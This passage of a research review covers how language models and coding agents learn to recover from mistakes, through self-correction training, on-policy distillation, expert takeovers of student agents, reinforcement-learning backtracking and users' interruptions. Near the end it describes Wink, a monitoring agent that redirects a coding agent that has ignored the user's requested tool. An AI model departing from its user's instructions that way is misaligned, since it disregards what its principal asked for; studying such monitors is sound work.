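Light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters, failed to teach correction to a model already trained on correct solutions. Ye and colleagues concluded that models should learn correction during pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a large body of text. Training all the parameters afterwards also worked, but it took as much computation as pretraining. Their models dealt only with artificial problems, so the result may not hold for a general model trained on many kinds of text.

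Later researchers added self-correction after pretraining. *S²R* (2025) first trains a model on constructed examples of checking and correcting its answers, then applies reinforcement learning. Existing models tended to check an answer by solving the problem again, so the examples include checks that test the answer in a different way.

### A teacher that comments on the student's text

In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes an answer and a larger teacher model scores every token of it. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) connects the method to Ross and colleagues' work on imitation learning. As in DAgger, the expert gives feedback on situations that the learner itself has reached. A common objective, given in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026), is to minimise

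$$\sum_{x} \pi_S(x)\,\big(\log \pi_S(x) - \log \pi_T(x)\big),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student's policy, $\pi_T$ is the teacher's and the sum runs over every text $x$ that the student could write. Suppose the student gave one of its tokens a probability of 60 per cent and the teacher gives it 10 per cent. That token adds $\log 6$, or about 1.79, to the difference in brackets. If the teacher also gives it 60 per cent, it adds nothing.

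Companies already use on-policy distillation to train production models, according to *CoRD* (2026), but the method gives the student no practice in situations that only the teacher reaches. *CoRD* found that the student's distance from the teacher was 1.5 to 2.4 times as large in those situations as in the student's own, and that on-policy distillation left most of that gap in place. The proposed remedy lets the teacher replace some of the student's tokens as the student writes.

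*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) finds that the teacher's feedback is also less reliable on text the teacher would never have written, so it first trains the teacher on unfinished student answers. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) add in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* that the problem can grow over successive rounds, because each updated student generates the text for the next one.

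A teacher can give better feedback by continuing the student's text for several tokens instead of scoring one. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) finds that longer continuations make the feedback less noisy but move away from the situations the student will reach. Hu and colleagues end each robot run after the takeover for a similar reason.

An alternative remedy avoids the computation needed to generate student text during training. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reduces exposure bias by mixing two kinds of label, the teacher's chosen token and its full set of probabilities. Noise injection similarly removes the need for a robot to practise its own mistakes.

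### Coding agents that start badly and get help

Lauffer and colleagues measured how coding agents drift from the expert they copied. They ran two students and their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 times each on ten software bugs. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers and compared the distributions. The distance between student and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Different samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together. Some of the drift may reflect harmless differences in approach, but it leaves the student in situations that its demonstrations don't cover.

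To supply examples from those situations, the researchers let a student start on a bug and handed control to the expert at a random turn within the first 30. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed the project's tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns.

The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The student had 32 billion parameters and had already learned from 2,000 expert demonstrations.

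| Additional training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| The same, but also copying the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The best mixture resolved 20 more issues than demonstrations alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A smaller student also benefited more from takeovers than from demonstrations, which makes the result more credible.

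Copying the student's turns removed almost the whole gain, whereas Ye and colleagues' inserted mistakes did no harm. The most likely explanation is that their mistakes were short, random and clearly marked, while a coding agent's can run for dozens of turns and follow the same pattern each time. In the smaller student, however, copying its turns made no difference.

Some runs that passed the tests were also poor examples, because the agent repeated an action or read files over and over before succeeding. These runs made up only 3.6 per cent of the larger student's data, but success was lower when they were left in.

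Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late takeovers, using equal amounts of data. The success rate was 31.0 per cent when the expert took over in turns 0 to 6, 32.4 per cent in turns 7 to 15, and 32.6 per cent in turns 16 to 30. The highest and lowest rates differ by only eight issues, so the results are weak evidence for taking over later.

#### Switching control at every turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used DAgger's coin toss to decide whether the student or the teacher acts at each turn. Human drivers found the frequent switching awkward because they needed time to get used to the controls, but a model doesn't need that time.

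They compared this with other training methods on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues, using students with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Teacher demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
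| Coin toss at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The methods rank in the same order for both students. For the larger student, the coin toss beat demonstrations by about 30 issues, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead of about 17 issues over on-policy distillation is less certain. The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because that method trained on only 293 tasks, while the others could draw on 2,338.

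Li and colleagues attribute the weaker result of on-policy distillation to a slow start. A weak student soon gets stuck, and the teacher then comments on a run that is no longer making progress. Early in training, the smaller student resolved 20 of 100 issues with the coin toss and 13 with on-policy distillation.

They also used the formula above to track how far the smaller student was from the teacher on the student's own runs. Training on demonstrations at first reduced the distance from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training raised it to 0.126. With the coin toss, it stayed near 0.10. This is direct evidence that more training on demonstrations can leave a student further from its teacher in the situations the student reaches.

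It is unclear how much of either study's gain came from better recovery, because neither measured how often an agent made a mistake and then fixed it. In Lauffer and colleagues' study, among the runs that produced no code change, 50.0 per cent got stuck in a loop after training on demonstrations and 53.7 per cent did after training on the best mixture. That share would probably have fallen if takeovers had mainly taught the agent to escape from dead ends.

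### Backtracking without demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to backtrack even when that stage of training includes no demonstrations of backtracking. It is much less certain whether reinforcement learning creates the skill or strengthens one the model already had.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with rule-based rewards. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes how it began to reflect on its work and correct itself without supervised examples of reasoning. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) reports the same behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning alone. Its evidence is three sample answers in which the model checks its work, finds errors and returns to an earlier step. These show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often, or whether the model did it before reinforcement learning.

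*SRPO* (2025) counted phrases associated with reflection and backtracking and found that they became more frequent during reinforcement learning. But the list of phrases includes "but" and "maybe", which a model can write without changing its answer.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model, one that has only been through pretraining, sometimes checked its own work before reinforcement learning began, and that reinforcement learning did not substantially increase this behaviour. *Understanding Aha Moments* cites a similar finding. Base models may well have learned from text in which people correct themselves, so "without demonstrations" describes only the last stage of training.

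A better test looks for changes in the model's answer rather than for particular words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal numbers instead of written text. It counts a backtrack when one answer leads for at least three steps, then a different one leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. Models backtracked in 32 per cent of cases, and accuracy was 34 per cent higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72 per cent of backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. But only 52 per cent of backtracks ended at the correct answer, so a change of answer does not always mean that the model recovered from a mistake.

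### When a user stops an agent

A person who overrides a coding agent usually stops it, explains what is wrong and lets it continue. The person describes the correction and the agent carries it out, whereas a driver who takes a car's steering wheel makes the correction directly. The recording of a coding override therefore contains a judgment of the agent's work, and often a reason, but not necessarily an expert action to copy.

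*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to share. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns. After another 45.7 per cent, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. These users were early adopters with public projects, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

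Although users corrected the agent often, a language model that rated the success of each session from 0 to 100 gave 87.5 per cent of sessions a score of at least 50. Many users made corrections because they had detailed requirements, and they kept asking for changes until the agent met them.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, reports that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users (The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the main figures). Their supervision was closer to HG-DAgger's arrangement, in which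 the learner acts until a watching human steps in.

Interruptions are less common when the agent works on its own and submits a finished change for review. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Nadi (2026) examined 7,581 such submissions and found no human intervention in 58 per cent. After a first intervention, the agent's next run was 8.4 minutes shorter. Many of the requests were small, so the shorter run doesn't show that the correction made the agent more efficient.

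#### What an interruption can teach

An interruption does not always mean that the agent made a mistake. Users in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* stepped in when an agent made an error or got stuck in a loop, but also over preferences they had never mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on interruptions, including some in which the user corrects a mistake in their original request. A method like RLIF, which penalises the last action before every takeover, would count all these interruptions as the agent's mistakes.

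The quality of a correction also depends on who gives it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4 per cent of novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15 per cent of experts'. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the task. But a model rated users' expertise based partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the ratings may partly reflect how well the session went.

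Software can provide some of the corrections. *Wink* (2026) describes a second agent that watches a coding agent and steps in when it departs from its instructions. In one case, the coding agent started reviewing code by hand although the user had asked for a particular tool, and the second agent redirected it. The developers tested the system in a production environment used by thousands of programmers. These corrections repair the current run but don't by themselves change the policy.

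The obvious next step is to train on users' corrections, which are plentiful. If the Claude Code rates held for all 229,000 prompts in *SWE-chat*, the collection would contain about 10,000 interruptions and 105,000 other corrections, far more than Lauffer and colleagues' 961 takeovers. An engineer could pair the situation before each correction with what the agent did after it, and keep the pairs where the new code passed its tests.

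None of these user studies trained an agent that way. Baumann and colleagues list later projects that used their data to build benchmarks, simulate users and test safety measures. The evidence that takeovers improve coding agents therefore comes from experiments in which a stronger model acted as the expert. A comparable test with human corrections would have to distinguish the agent's mistakes from cases where the user changed their mind.
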